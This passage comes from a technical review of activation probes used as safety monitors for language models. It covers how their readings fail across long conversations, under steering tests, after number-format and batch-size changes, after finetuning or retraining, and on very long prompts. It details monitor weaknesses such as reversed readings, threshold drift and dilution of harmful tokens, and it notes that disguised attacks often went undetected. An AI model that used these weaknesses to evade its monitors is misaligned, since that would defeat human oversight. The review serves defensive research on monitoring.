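Some of this persistence probably comes from the similarity between consecutive questions. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, and a model may refuse two similar requests even if the first doesn't influence the second. Persistence largely disappeared when they shuffled the topics, which fits both this explanation and their own view that a coherent conversation traps the model in a pattern.

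A further test therefore held the question fixed and compared cases in which the previous turn had gone differently. For Llama 3.1 8B, the sums for the two refusal datasets were 1.05 and 1.17, far below the averages of 1.59 and 1.57 in the main test. This suggests that earlier refusals have some effect, but a much smaller one. The comparison isn't exact, because the further test covers one model and only questions that the model sometimes refused.

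Persistence tended to be higher when there was a larger angle between the average activations with and without the behaviour (rank correlation 0.78 across models and datasets). The angle was 34–67 degrees for refusal and 6–14 degrees for false answers. When the researchers shuffled the topics, persistence fell but the angles remained similar, so a behaviour can stay easy to read even when it doesn't persist.

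If a monitor's errors persist too, they will cluster. Gao's earlier calculation assumed ten independent readings with a 5% false alarm rate, which gives about 40% of harmless tasks at least one false alarm. Suppose instead that half of the readings straight after a false alarm are also false alarms. To keep the overall rate at 5%, the chance after a quiet reading must be about 2.6%. The share of tasks with at least one false alarm is then:

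*1 − 0.95 × 0.974⁹ ≈ 25%*

The average number of false alarms per task is still 0.5, but they are concentrated in fewer tasks. An operator therefore has to measure false alarms on whole conversations instead of calculating them from single readings.

### Readings that follow a story

A reading can change during a text and still be reliable, because the thing it measures may have changed. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stories in Space*, using emotions in short stories. After each sentence, they asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was so far. They also ran the model on the story without questions and saved the activation at the end of each sentence.

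Linear probes on those activations predicted the ratings for new stories with a typical error of 0.09 on ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole and rose again when he rescued the creatures trapped there. A fixed probe could track such changes. Bigelow and colleagues describe them as a path through a space of emotions.

This is an easier test than the one Gemma's factuality probe failed. The mood probe's training data included sentences from many points in similar stories, and its target was the model's own rating of each story's mood. If that rating was wrong, a probe that reproduced it would still score well.

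Bigelow and colleagues also mapped the emotions twice, once from the model's ratings and once from its activations. The arrangement was consistent, with a correlation of 0.92 between the distances on the two maps. But accurate readings didn't require such a clear arrangement. The map for a set of unrelated concepts lacked one, yet the probes' error was only slightly higher, at 0.11.

### Statistics that change along a text

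Even when a direction keeps its meaning, the activations around it may change as a text gets longer. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Priors in Time* that ordinary SAEs don't allow for this. An SAE's training loss adds up a separate term for each token and treats every position alike. This assumes that the features at one token are statistically independent of those at the next, and that the number of features needed doesn't depend on the position.

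They found that neither assumption fits language models. Activations varied in more dimensions later in a text, and combinations of the previous 500 tokens' activations could account for up to 80% of an activation's variance. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional space, 500 random directions would account for about 22%. A TopK SAE that allows 64 features at every token may therefore have too few at token 1,000. It may then represent nearly identical neighbouring activations with different sets of features.

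These findings concern statistics and don't show that any particular feature changes its meaning, so Lubana et al. and Lampinen et al. identify different risks. A feature for deception could keep its meaning but become less likely to fire late in a long text because too many other features compete for the same 64 places. Gemma's factuality reading, by contrast, reversed even though Lampinen et al. used no SAE.

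Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into two parts:

*activation ≈ part predictable from earlier tokens + new part*

An attention mechanism builds the predictable part of each activation from earlier activations, and an SAE represents the rest. For example, the topic so far may have kept the first number of a toy activation near 4. If a new word then produces (4, 2), the predictable part is (4, 0) and the new part is (0, 2). The method still assumes that the new parts are unrelated from one token to the next, but it no longer assumes this about whole activations.

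On Gemma-2-2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as the better SAEs. Its predictable part was much more similar to the slowly changing part of the activations than the SAEs were, scoring 0.75 compared with 0.35–0.37. In 50 artificial stories, the predictable parts of two tokens were more alike when the tokens came from the same event. In chat transcripts, the predictable part separated the user's words from the assistant's.

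Some of this smoothness comes from the design, since a weighted average of earlier tokens tends to change slowly. The match with events and speakers is more informative than the smoothness. However, the predictable part can use many features at once, so it lacks the short list of active features that makes an SAE easy to read.

The evidence that the model uses this structure is weaker. Lubana and colleagues gave the model word sequences from a random walk on an invented network, then edited its activations to move it to another point on the network. Edits using the predictable part had the expected effect for four of nine points, while edits using ordinary SAE codes had none.

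Training on Llama was also sometimes unstable until the researchers changed how the SAE part selected features. The predictable part played a smaller role in a deep layer. The researchers present the method as an example for others to improve. Their tests show that it captures context better, but not that an alarm based on it would keep working throughout a conversation like the one about chakras.

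### What a monitor could do

The simplest precaution is to include long conversations when fitting a probe and setting its threshold. Some evidence suggests this could help with role-play, since von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on wrong answers given on request and it detected characters' false answers. But their characters came from a short prompt, and later conversations reversed the readings of Gemma's factuality probe even though its training had included opposite-day answers. A developer would need to train on several kinds of conversation and test on a kind left out of training, as with the tasks in the previous section.

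An operator could also make the threshold depend on context. If scores for harmless conversations rise steadily with length, a separate threshold for each range of turns would keep the false alarm rate stable. But a new threshold can't correct scores that have reversed. A second reading, such as the position on the Assistant Axis, might show when to distrust the first. If the second reading fell outside the range seen in calibration, the monitor could report "unknown" and send the conversation to a reviewer. The developer would have to check that these out-of-range readings coincide with the reversals.

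A monitor could also track changes in a reading, though a sudden change may only reflect a new request, such as the user asking for a poem. A more direct check would be to copy the conversation every few turns, add questions with known answers to the copy, which the user would never see, and test whether the probe still ranks the answers correctly. The model can reuse its stored calculations for the conversation, so each question requires processing only a few extra tokens.

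Whether a check reveals the reversals in Gemma depends heavily on the questions used. Generic facts would not have revealed them, because the probe still separated those facts. Questions on the conversation's topic would have, but the operator would need to know the topic and the correct answers in advance. Questions about the model's identity need no such preparation. Gemma's accuracy on them fell from 90% to 63% after the chakra conversation, but only to 87% after the consciousness conversation, where they would have given little warning.

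## Does a direction that detects a concept also control it?

A direction that detects a concept very accurately may be nearly useless for controlling it. A monitor can read a direction that the model's later layers never use, but steering adds a vector along that direction and relies on those layers to turn the vector into the intended behaviour.

### Why a good probe can be a bad vector to add

In the earlier example, the two overlapping concepts have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the probe weights (1, −0.75) correct for the overlap. Adding these weights to an activation to strengthen the first concept changes the activation by 1.56 × (1, 0) − 0.94 × (0.6, 0.8), which adds the first concept but also subtracts a large amount of the second.

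Sadeghi and Becker explain the gap between probing and steering in a similar way. Under ideal conditions, multiplying the best probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the difference of means, up to a scale factor. The weights therefore detect the concept but don't represent the change it makes in the activations. They tested directions between the two in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the difference of means than the best directions for probing. How much this matters depends on the concept. For sentiment, unlike truthfulness, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means (99–111% of the effect).

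A direction may also reflect an earlier step in the model's computation than the behaviour someone wants to control. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compares two directions in Gemma 2 2B, one for whether the model represents a name as made up and one for refusing to answer. A model could represent a name as made up and still answer, if its later layers don't link that representation to refusal.

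### What determines the effect of a push

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive a formula for how a small push changes the next token. A token's logit is the score that the model converts into its probability. The formula uses five symbols:

- *h* is the activation at one token and layer.
- *v* is the vector that someone adds to *h*.
- *J* is the Jacobian from *h* to the logits, so *Jv* is approximately how much the push changes each logit.
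- *p* is the list of token probabilities before the push.
- *r* has a 1 for every token that expresses the concept, such as "cannot" for refusal, and a 0 for every other token.

The derivation has three steps:

1. A token's probability changes by about *its probability × (the change in its own logit − the average change in all logits)*, where the average is weighted by *p*. A token therefore gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average.
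2. Adding up these changes for the tokens marked in *r* gives the covariance of *r* and *Jv*, also weighted by *p*.
3. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations (σ) and a correlation, so:

*change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × correlation(r, Jv)*

Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, alignment and responsiveness. Capacity is how strongly the push changes the logits relative to one another. Alignment is how much the push favours the concept's tokens over the rest. Responsiveness depends only on the context, and equals √(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the total probability of the concept's tokens. It is 0.4 when *q* is 0.2, but 0.01 when *q* is 0.0001.

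Suppose the next token must be "cannot", "sure" or "here", with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the concept is refusal. Four different pushes give:

| Change in the logits of "cannot", "sure" and "here" | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| +0.02, 0, 0 | 0.008 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.003 |
| +1, +2, 0 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
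| +1, +3, 0 | 1.36 | 0.40 | −0.15 | −0.08 |

The product is a rate that holds for small pushes, so a tenth of the push in the top row raises the probability of "cannot" by about 0.032. In the bottom row, the logit of "cannot" rises but its probability falls, because the logit of "sure" rises more.

### Measurements in four models

Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. To find the tokens for each concept, they had another language model write sentences that expressed the concept and neutral sentences, then kept the tokens that appeared only in the first group.

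They found that the output is sensitive to few directions. They measured this with an effective number of directions, which would be 10 if ten directions shared all the sensitivity equally. The median was between 23 and 47 depending on the model, or 0.7–1.2% of the dimensions. It was 8–13 in early layers and 37–97 in late ones, and which directions the output was sensitive to changed with the context. Difference-of-means directions had 90% more capacity than random directions, while linear probes had only 38% more.

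How readily a model responds to steering limits what even a well-chosen vector can do. At strengths that kept the text fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the likeliest 2.5%. Random vectors produced the same pattern, so the limit seems to come mainly from the context. Sadeghi and Becker's experiments with trivia questions, in which they steered three models towards admitting ignorance, fit this explanation. Steering increased such replies by 18–44 percentage points when a model's wrong answer had varied between attempts, but by only 2–5 points when the model had mostly repeated the same wrong answer.

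To study alignment, Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would best promote a concept in each context. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts were nearly perpendicular. They became more similar in later layers, but in most of the models their average cosine similarity stayed below 0.2. Two directions with a low cosine similarity could still have the same effect, so they also tested the best direction from one context in another. The transferred direction kept less than 10% of the local best direction's alignment in early layers, and at most 40% in later ones. A fixed steering vector can still work because it only needs some alignment in most contexts.

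The effect of adding a vector also depends on the token where it is added. The researchers added a vector for "green" at different tokens in "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Adding it at the word "green" had 3.2 times as much effect on the answer as adding it at the final token, even though "green" comes seven positions earlier. The final token had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at "green".

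They then steered the models on 16,000 passages of web text and, for each factor, compared cases in the top quarter with cases in the bottom quarter. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make a vector suppress its own concept. Low alignment might also explain why steering had the reverse effect on Gemma after the chakra conversation, but nobody has measured the factors there.

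This analysis suits concepts that have their own vocabulary. A word can get onto a concept's list by chance if it doesn't appear in the neutral sentences. A more serious problem for monitoring is that a deceptive reply may use exactly the same words as an honest one, in which case no list of tokens would distinguish them.

### Causal probes

If ordinary probes steer badly because they use directions that barely affect the output, restricting them to directions that affect it more should help. For each concept and layer, Shafran and Geva averaged the output's sensitivity over their example sentences, kept the 128 directions to which it was most sensitive, and trained a linear probe, which they call a causal probe, using only those directions.

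A language model graded the text each model produced when steered with each kind of probe, judging its fluency and how clearly it expressed the concept. Causal probes had a higher median score than the other kind, by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. However, they often did no better than the difference of means, which is simpler to compute.

Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. That loss is small for someone who wants to steer the model, but it raises the error rate from 6.2% to 9.6%, an increase of about half. This would be hard to accept in a monitor for rare events unless the causal probe held up better on unfamiliar inputs. Shafran and Geva tested detection only on new sentences of the same kind, so we don't know whether it does.

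### How reliably steering works

Studies found steering unreliable well before anyone separated these factors. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of the same vector varied from input to input. For some concepts, biases unrelated to the concept explained much of this variation. The vectors often still worked when the prompt changed, but for several concepts a reasonable rewording made them fail.

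Later work found some warning signs that developers can use to tell when a steering vector may be unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that vectors steer more reliably when the example pairs used to compute them differ in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations are well separated. It measures the similarity in direction by the cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference. Suppose two pairs differ by (3, 1) and (3, −1). The average difference is (3, 0), which has a cosine of 0.95 with each. If the pairs instead differ by (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), which points the same way but has a cosine of only 0.32 with each. Good separation, which makes a concept easy to detect, is therefore also some evidence that the direction can control it.

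*SteeringControl* (2025) tested five steering methods on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. No method was reliable in general. Success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, and poor combinations also changed untargeted behaviours.

AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025), compares steering with other ways of making a model include a concept in its replies. A language model grades each reply from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the user's instruction and including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a 0 on any of them makes the final score 0. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than steering, and SAE features did worse than several simple baselines.

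Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels partly caused the SAE result. They relabelled features in Gemma 2 9B by checking which ones fired on Stack Exchange posts with a given tag, such as "baseball". With the new labels, steering came close to AxBench's results for LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small number of added weights, though it still did worse than prompting. The new labels were also simpler, and prompting improved with them too, so easier concepts explain some of the gain. But steering also closed most of its gap with prompting in how well replies included the concept, which easier concepts alone would not explain.

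Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised that features chosen almost entirely for detecting a tag could also steer the model towards it. An SAE feature has an advantage over a probe here because it detects with an encoder vector and steers with a separate decoder vector.

### Do steering vectors contain the concept's SAE feature?

Shukla's comparison of steering vectors with SAE features also included a recovery test. If a vector for "baseball" represents that concept, its decomposition into SAE features should include the baseball feature. The test covered four steering methods at five layers. In every combination, the matching feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of the 950 concepts (about four), which was not significantly better than chance.

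The result could mean that steering vectors change behaviour without representing the concept, or it could come from the way the test matches vectors to features. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) needed 48 to 113 features to account for half the squared length of each steering vector, so a top-20 list would leave out most of such a vector. Still, a feature that represented the concept by itself would probably appear near the top.

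*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) describes two further problems with running a steering vector through an SAE's encoder. The encoder adds fixed offsets meant for ordinary activations, and the paper found the same top five features for its steering vectors as for a vector of zeros. The encoder also can't output negative strengths, although about half of the 100 features most strongly aligned with each steering vector were aligned negatively. If a vector added 3 of one feature and removed 2 of another, the encoder would output only the first. Comparing the steering vector with the decoder vectors by cosine avoids both problems, so they don't explain why Shukla's most effective vectors were nearly perpendicular to the matching features.

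The problem could instead be the dictionary, which may have no feature for the concept, may have split it into several, or may have the wrong label on the right feature. Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that wrong labels are common enough to matter. Even a correctly labelled feature may not be the best vector to add. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) learns a rotation that turns decoder vectors into more effective steering vectors, so a good steering vector does not have to be close to the feature it promotes.

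Finally, the steering vectors may be poor. When Henry fitted directions to separate halves of the examples in the base version of this model, their average cosine was 0.76, well below the 0.97 found in other models. Noise of this size can't explain the result alone, because it implies a cosine of about 0.87 between each estimate and the true direction, which would weaken a real match but not hide it. Irrelevant content in the vectors is a more likely problem, since Shukla found that vectors computed directly from activations mostly matched features for formatting and syntax.

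Independent evidence indicates that a vector can change behaviour without lying along a concept's own direction. In the 35B model, the steering vectors for traits such as autonomy and persistence were nearly perpendicular to one another (no cosine above 0.086), yet they had overlapping effects on behaviour. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports function vectors that steer with over 90% accuracy but give incoherent words when read through the model's output weights.

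A positive control would help show whether the failure comes from the test itself. A researcher could choose features that reliably produce a concept when added, train steering vectors for those concepts, and check whether the test recovers the features. If it didn't, the low rate in the main experiment would provide little evidence about whether steering vectors represent concepts.

### When an intervention creates the effect it measures

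Some causal tests, called patching, copy part of an activation from one run of the model into another. If copying the component along one direction changes the answer, that direction seems to carry the information the model uses to answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes how this inference can be wrong.

Suppose an MLP block has two internal numbers. The first is 1 for one input and −1 for another, but the block's output weights for it are 0. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. Patching both numbers from the second input, (−1, 0), into a run on the first, (1, 0), does not change the output.

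The next patch changes the activation only along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). The two activations have components of 0.71 and −0.71 along it, so the patch adds −1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), which is (−1, −1). The activation becomes (0, −1), so a difference in the disconnected first number has changed the dormant second number. This changes the output, although the model never uses the second number for either input.

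This also happened in a real model that had to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching an illusory direction in an MLP block reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, compared with −8% for patching the whole block. It is suspicious when a subspace has a large effect and the whole block has almost none, but this doesn't prove an illusion, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues considered valid also had a larger effect than patching everything at its location. Wu and colleagues have replied that such effects can still be meaningful. Checking that the patched activation has a normal size doesn't rule out an illusion either, because the patch can activate a dormant route without making the activation unusually large.

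The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect, because such a search can select a direction that changes the output by any route. Computing a difference of means involves no such search. The steering vectors with the largest effects in Shukla's test were trained on the model's behaviour, so dormant routes might account for some of their effect.

### What causal tests add to a monitor

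Intervening on a model can help establish what a probe detects. Suppose a developer worries that a deception probe only detects long replies. If adding the probe's direction to the model's activations makes answers misleading without making them longer, and random vectors of the same magnitude don't have this effect, then reply length is an unlikely explanation for the probe's readings. High accuracy on similar examples could not show this.

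Failing such a test counts less against a monitor. The developer may have tried the vector in contexts where the model was very unlikely to deceive anyone, so the vector had almost no effect. Tests are better run where the behaviour is already plausible. Even a direction that has no influence on behaviour may still give accurate readings.

A successful intervention also doesn't show that the monitor will catch every case. If a model represents a concept along one direction in 70% of cases and along another in the rest, steering along the first could work every time, while a monitor that reads only the first would miss the other 30%. When Henry removed the estimated direction for a concept in GPT-2, a measure of how well the concept could still be read fell from 0.995 to 0.64. In Gemma 2 2B, it stayed at about 0.95. The direction estimates for Gemma are noisy, but this result is what we would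 expect if the concept were also readable elsewhere.

A developer who only wants to be alerted when a concept appears should therefore choose a probe mainly by how well it detects that concept on unfamiliar inputs. If the method changes the model in response to a reading, as activation capping does, the developer should run the causal tests in the kinds of context where it will intervene.

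## Does a reading survive retraining and changes in how the model is run?

A monitor's readings can change on the same inputs if someone changes the model or the way it runs. These changes range from small differences in how the computer rounds numbers to retraining the model from scratch.

### Why the same model gives different numbers

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. If we round every step to three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Each number in an activation is the result of thousands of additions. A graphics processor may group them differently depending on the batch size (the number of requests it handles together), and different processors may use different routines. Rounding error also depends on the number format. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, keeps between two and three significant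 digits, float16 keeps about three, and 32-bit numbers keep about seven.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measures how changing the number format and batch size affects probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The 768 probes classify film-review sentiment or spam, and each is either a logistic regression or a neural network with one or three hidden layers. Khatri trained each probe at a batch size of 4 in one number format, then tested it at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in each usable format. The probes read either the last token of the prompt or the 5th, 10th or 20th token that the model generated.

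### Benign, consequential and invalid changes

Khatri sorts numerical disturbances into three classes. A benign disturbance changes the activations without changing any verdict. For probes that read the prompt, disturbances were nearly always benign. In bfloat16, changing the batch size typically moved an activation by about 1% of its length in the two larger models. Probe accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, though, and only about one verdict in 1,300 changed. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

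When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model writes, and everything after that builds on different text. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 altered the first generated token in 2.1% of cases and the 20th in 25%. Across all changes of batch size and format, verdicts at the 20th token differed for 12.9% of replies whose text had diverged, but for only 0.15% of replies whose text matched at the positions checked.

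At the 20th token, 2.76% of all verdicts changed, but accuracy on the same examples changed by an average of only 0.31 points, because new errors and new correct answers nearly cancelled out. AUROC changed by at most 0.0005. An operator would therefore see about the same number of alarms, but some would be on different replies. Whether a reply sets off an alarm could depend on how many other people were using the service at the time.

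The third class is a validity failure, in which the format can't represent the activations. Gemma 3 4B produces numbers above 65,504, the largest that float16 can hold. In that format, its activations at three of the four depths became "not a number", a code for an undefined result. Most programming languages treat any comparison with this code as false, so an alarm that fires when the score is above a threshold would never fire. The monitor therefore has to check for invalid values separately.

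Safety monitors may be more sensitive to changes in how the model is run than these results suggest. Sentiment and spam are easy to detect, so few examples lie close to the threshold. Khatri also tested only small batches and fairly small models. The study can't isolate the effect of hardware, because the 32-bit versions of the two larger models needed a different processor.

For monitoring generated text, Khatri suggests using routines that give the same result at any batch size, or running the finished text through the model again in a fixed configuration before applying the probe. The second option makes the probe's result for a given text repeatable, but the model may still generate different text each time.

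### Quantised and finetuned models

Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer bits, such as 4 or 8 instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper to run. Finetuning changes the weights by further training. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B and applied them unchanged to quantised and finetuned versions of the same models:

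| Change to the model | Median change in AUROC | Tests in which AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Tests in which it ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| Finetuning with LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

How much the probes degraded depended heavily on the concept. Probes for personal information started with a median AUROC of 0.848, which dropped by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests. Probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording started at 0.993 and dropped that much in only 8% of tests.

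After finetuning, the probes for high-stakes situations lost a median of only 0.014 in AUROC, but the share of true cases they caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points. Refitting probes on the finetuned models recovered most of the lost performance, so the concepts were still readable, but along different directions.

Other studies found that probes survived much heavier training. Tsatsos tested probes on chat models and on reasoning models trained on another model's outputs. The probes kept working although the safety direction had turned. On prompts from sources not used for fitting, AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. Refitting the probe on the new model improved AUROC on the main test set by only 0.006–0.033. In the reasoning models, directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", turned by similar amounts, so the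 turn doesn't show that training specifically damaged the representation of safety.

Truth probes also transferred well in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025). On all six datasets, a probe fitted on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and applied to the chat version had an accuracy within 4 percentage points of that of a probe fitted on the chat version. The base version's probe was more accurate on three datasets.

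The results may differ because the studies tested different layers. Duan averaged over six fixed layers, including some that a developer would probably not choose, while Tsatsos selected the layer that worked best on the base model. The concepts, token positions and kinds of training also differed, and no study has varied these factors one at a time.

A direction can be harder to reuse for steering than for detection. Du and colleagues found that removing the chat model's refusal direction from the chat model cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction from it only cut them to 95%. Part of this failure may come from a poor estimate of the base model's direction, since that model refused only 21% of harmful requests. Still, a developer who uses one direction for both detection and steering should test each use after an update.

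### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

Updates to a model can also cause threshold drift. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update multiplies every score by 1.2 and adds 0.5, the ranking of inputs and the AUROC stay the same. But the threshold is now only (2.33 − 0.5) / 1.2 ≈ 1.53 standard deviations above the new mean, so it flags 6.4% of harmless prompts.

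Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested frozen probes across 16 public updates to language models. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update and kept it fixed afterward. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison.

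Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false alarm rate back to 0.96–1.02 times the target on average in the nine comparisons from the first part of the study. Resetting the threshold this way requires no new labels, because a harmless prompt is still harmless after the model changes. But the stored prompts have to resemble real traffic. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous study of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B in which resetting worked only when the harmless inputs came from the same population as those used to validate the original threshold. In that study, thresholds also moved less when developers updated a model that was already post-trained than when they updated a base model.

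A developer can also try to repair the probe's input. Duan ran the old and new models on the same unlabelled texts, learned a map between their activations, and used it to convert the new activations for the old probe. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. The map doesn't make the old threshold valid, though. When Shire and Kim fitted such a map with a form of linear regression, the false alarm rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests.

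### Models trained again from scratch

Finetuning starts from the old weights, so directions in the new model usually stay related to those in the old one. Retraining from new random weights removes that relationship, much as retraining a sparse autoencoder from a new random start can produce a different dictionary.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, studied how much of a model's internal organisation comes back. They used 26 combinations of small transformer design and training method, up to the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained each combination 5 or 50 times with different seeds. To compare attention heads, they used each head's attention pattern, a table of how strongly it draws on each earlier token:

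1. Run two of the trained models on the same prompt and calculate the cosine between the patterns of two heads.
2. Average this over 100 prompts.
3. For each head in the first model, keep the best match in the same layer of the second.
4. Average these best matches over all the other trained models.

In one eight-layer design, the average score was close to 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Even 0.70 may overstate the agreement, because attention weights are never negative, which gives even unrelated patterns a positive cosine, and because keeping only the best match raises the score further. Training with AdamW, which limits the growth of the weights, made heads in the deeper models more repeatable with almost no effect on performance.

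The residual stream was more stable than the heads, according to a different measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares two models by building a table for each of how similar the activations are for every pair of prompts, then measuring how well the tables agree. The CKA and head scores are on different scales, so the size of the gap between them means little.

A high CKA also doesn't show that an old probe will work. Suppose the new model has the same arrangement of activations, turned by 90 degrees:

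| Prompt | Old model | New model | Old probe (1, 0) on old model | Old probe (1, 0) on new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | 3 | −1 |
| Harmful | (3, −1) | (1, 3) | 3 | 1 |
| Harmless | (−3, 1) | (−1, −3) | −3 | −1 |
| Harmless | (−3, −1) | (1, −3) | −3 | 1 |

All the distances between prompts are the same in both models, so CKA gives a perfect score of 1. But the old probe can no longer separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, while a new probe with weights (0, 1) separates them perfectly. Bali and colleagues didn't test probes across their models, but their result suggests that a retrained model may well organise its inputs similarly without using the same directions.

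### What to recheck after each change

The evidence supports different checks for different changes:

| Change | Check | Refit if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, processor or number format | Replay fixed texts in both configurations; look for invalid values and count changed verdicts | Usually nothing; reset the threshold if the false alarm rate has moved |
| Quantisation | The same, plus detection on labelled examples | The threshold; the probe only if detection remains too low |
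| Finetuning, or a new version trained from the old one | False alarms on harmless inputs and detection on labelled examples, for every concept monitored | The threshold by default; the probe as well if it ranks examples worse |
| Training from scratch, or a new design | Everything, as for a new monitor | Both the probe and the threshold |

After a model is updated, developers can reuse labels that describe the input, such as "this request asks for help with a cyberattack", and only have to run the same inputs through the new model. Labels such as "the model lied" or "the model refused" describe what the old model did, so developers have to collect and label new replies, or replay the old ones and accept that the new model might not have written them.

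The number of stored harmless inputs limits how precisely a developer can set a threshold. With 1,000 inputs, a threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate is based on only about ten scores, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%.

There is no direct evidence on frontier models, since these studies use open models, mostly small ones, and none tests a probe across versions of a commercial system such as Gemini or Claude. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) extends the method to larger open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by applying probes fitted on the original models to finetuned versions. It first checks that the probes generalise within the original model, which helps separate damage done by finetuning from weaknesses the probes already had. A company could run the same comparison on its own monitors before releasing each update to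 a frontier model.

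## What have monitors built on activations achieved in practice?

Google DeepMind has put activation probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. OpenAI runs probes on its own AI agents, and the interpretability company Goodfire has built probes to catch models that cheat on their tasks. Each probe is designed to detect something its developers chose in advance, and its error rate depends heavily on the inputs. One Gemini probe missed 3% of the attacks placed in very long prompts, but 42% of the attacks that another model had disguised.

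### Cyberattack requests in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built their probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from one layer near the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes the user's input, but not as it generates the reply. These requests are hard to identify because they can look much like requests from network defenders or ordinary programmers.

The training data contained attack prompts that security experts had selected and labelled, harmless security questions (such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked), invented multi-turn conversations, and ordinary traffic with personal information removed. The researchers left out very long prompts because training on them takes too many resources. If a model's activation for each token consists of 4,096 two-byte numbers, a prompt of one million tokens produces about 8 gigabytes of activations at a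 single layer. Training one probe on long prompts took 22 times as many resources.

Every test set differed from the training data in some way. Ordinary training prompts came from one Google product and ordinary test prompts from another. The researchers set thresholds using ordinary prompts unrelated to coding, then tested on coding prompts. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, with a request before, after or in the middle of the code. Other test sets contained conversations that turned malicious over several turns, known jailbreaks (prompts reworded to get past a model's safety training), and attacks that another model had disguised.

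### Why long prompts defeat simple probes

A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens is nearly useless on very long prompts. Suppose each harmful token scores 10 and each ordinary token scores −1. If 100 tokens in a 1,000-token prompt are harmful, the average is 0.1. If the prompt has 900,000 tokens and the same 100 are harmful, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt.

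An attention probe instead uses a weighted average, and learns to give more weight to tokens that seem relevant. Harmful tokens still get diluted, but it takes a longer prompt. If each of ten harmful tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the ten make up 91% of the average in a 1,000-token prompt but only 1.1% in a 900,000-token prompt.

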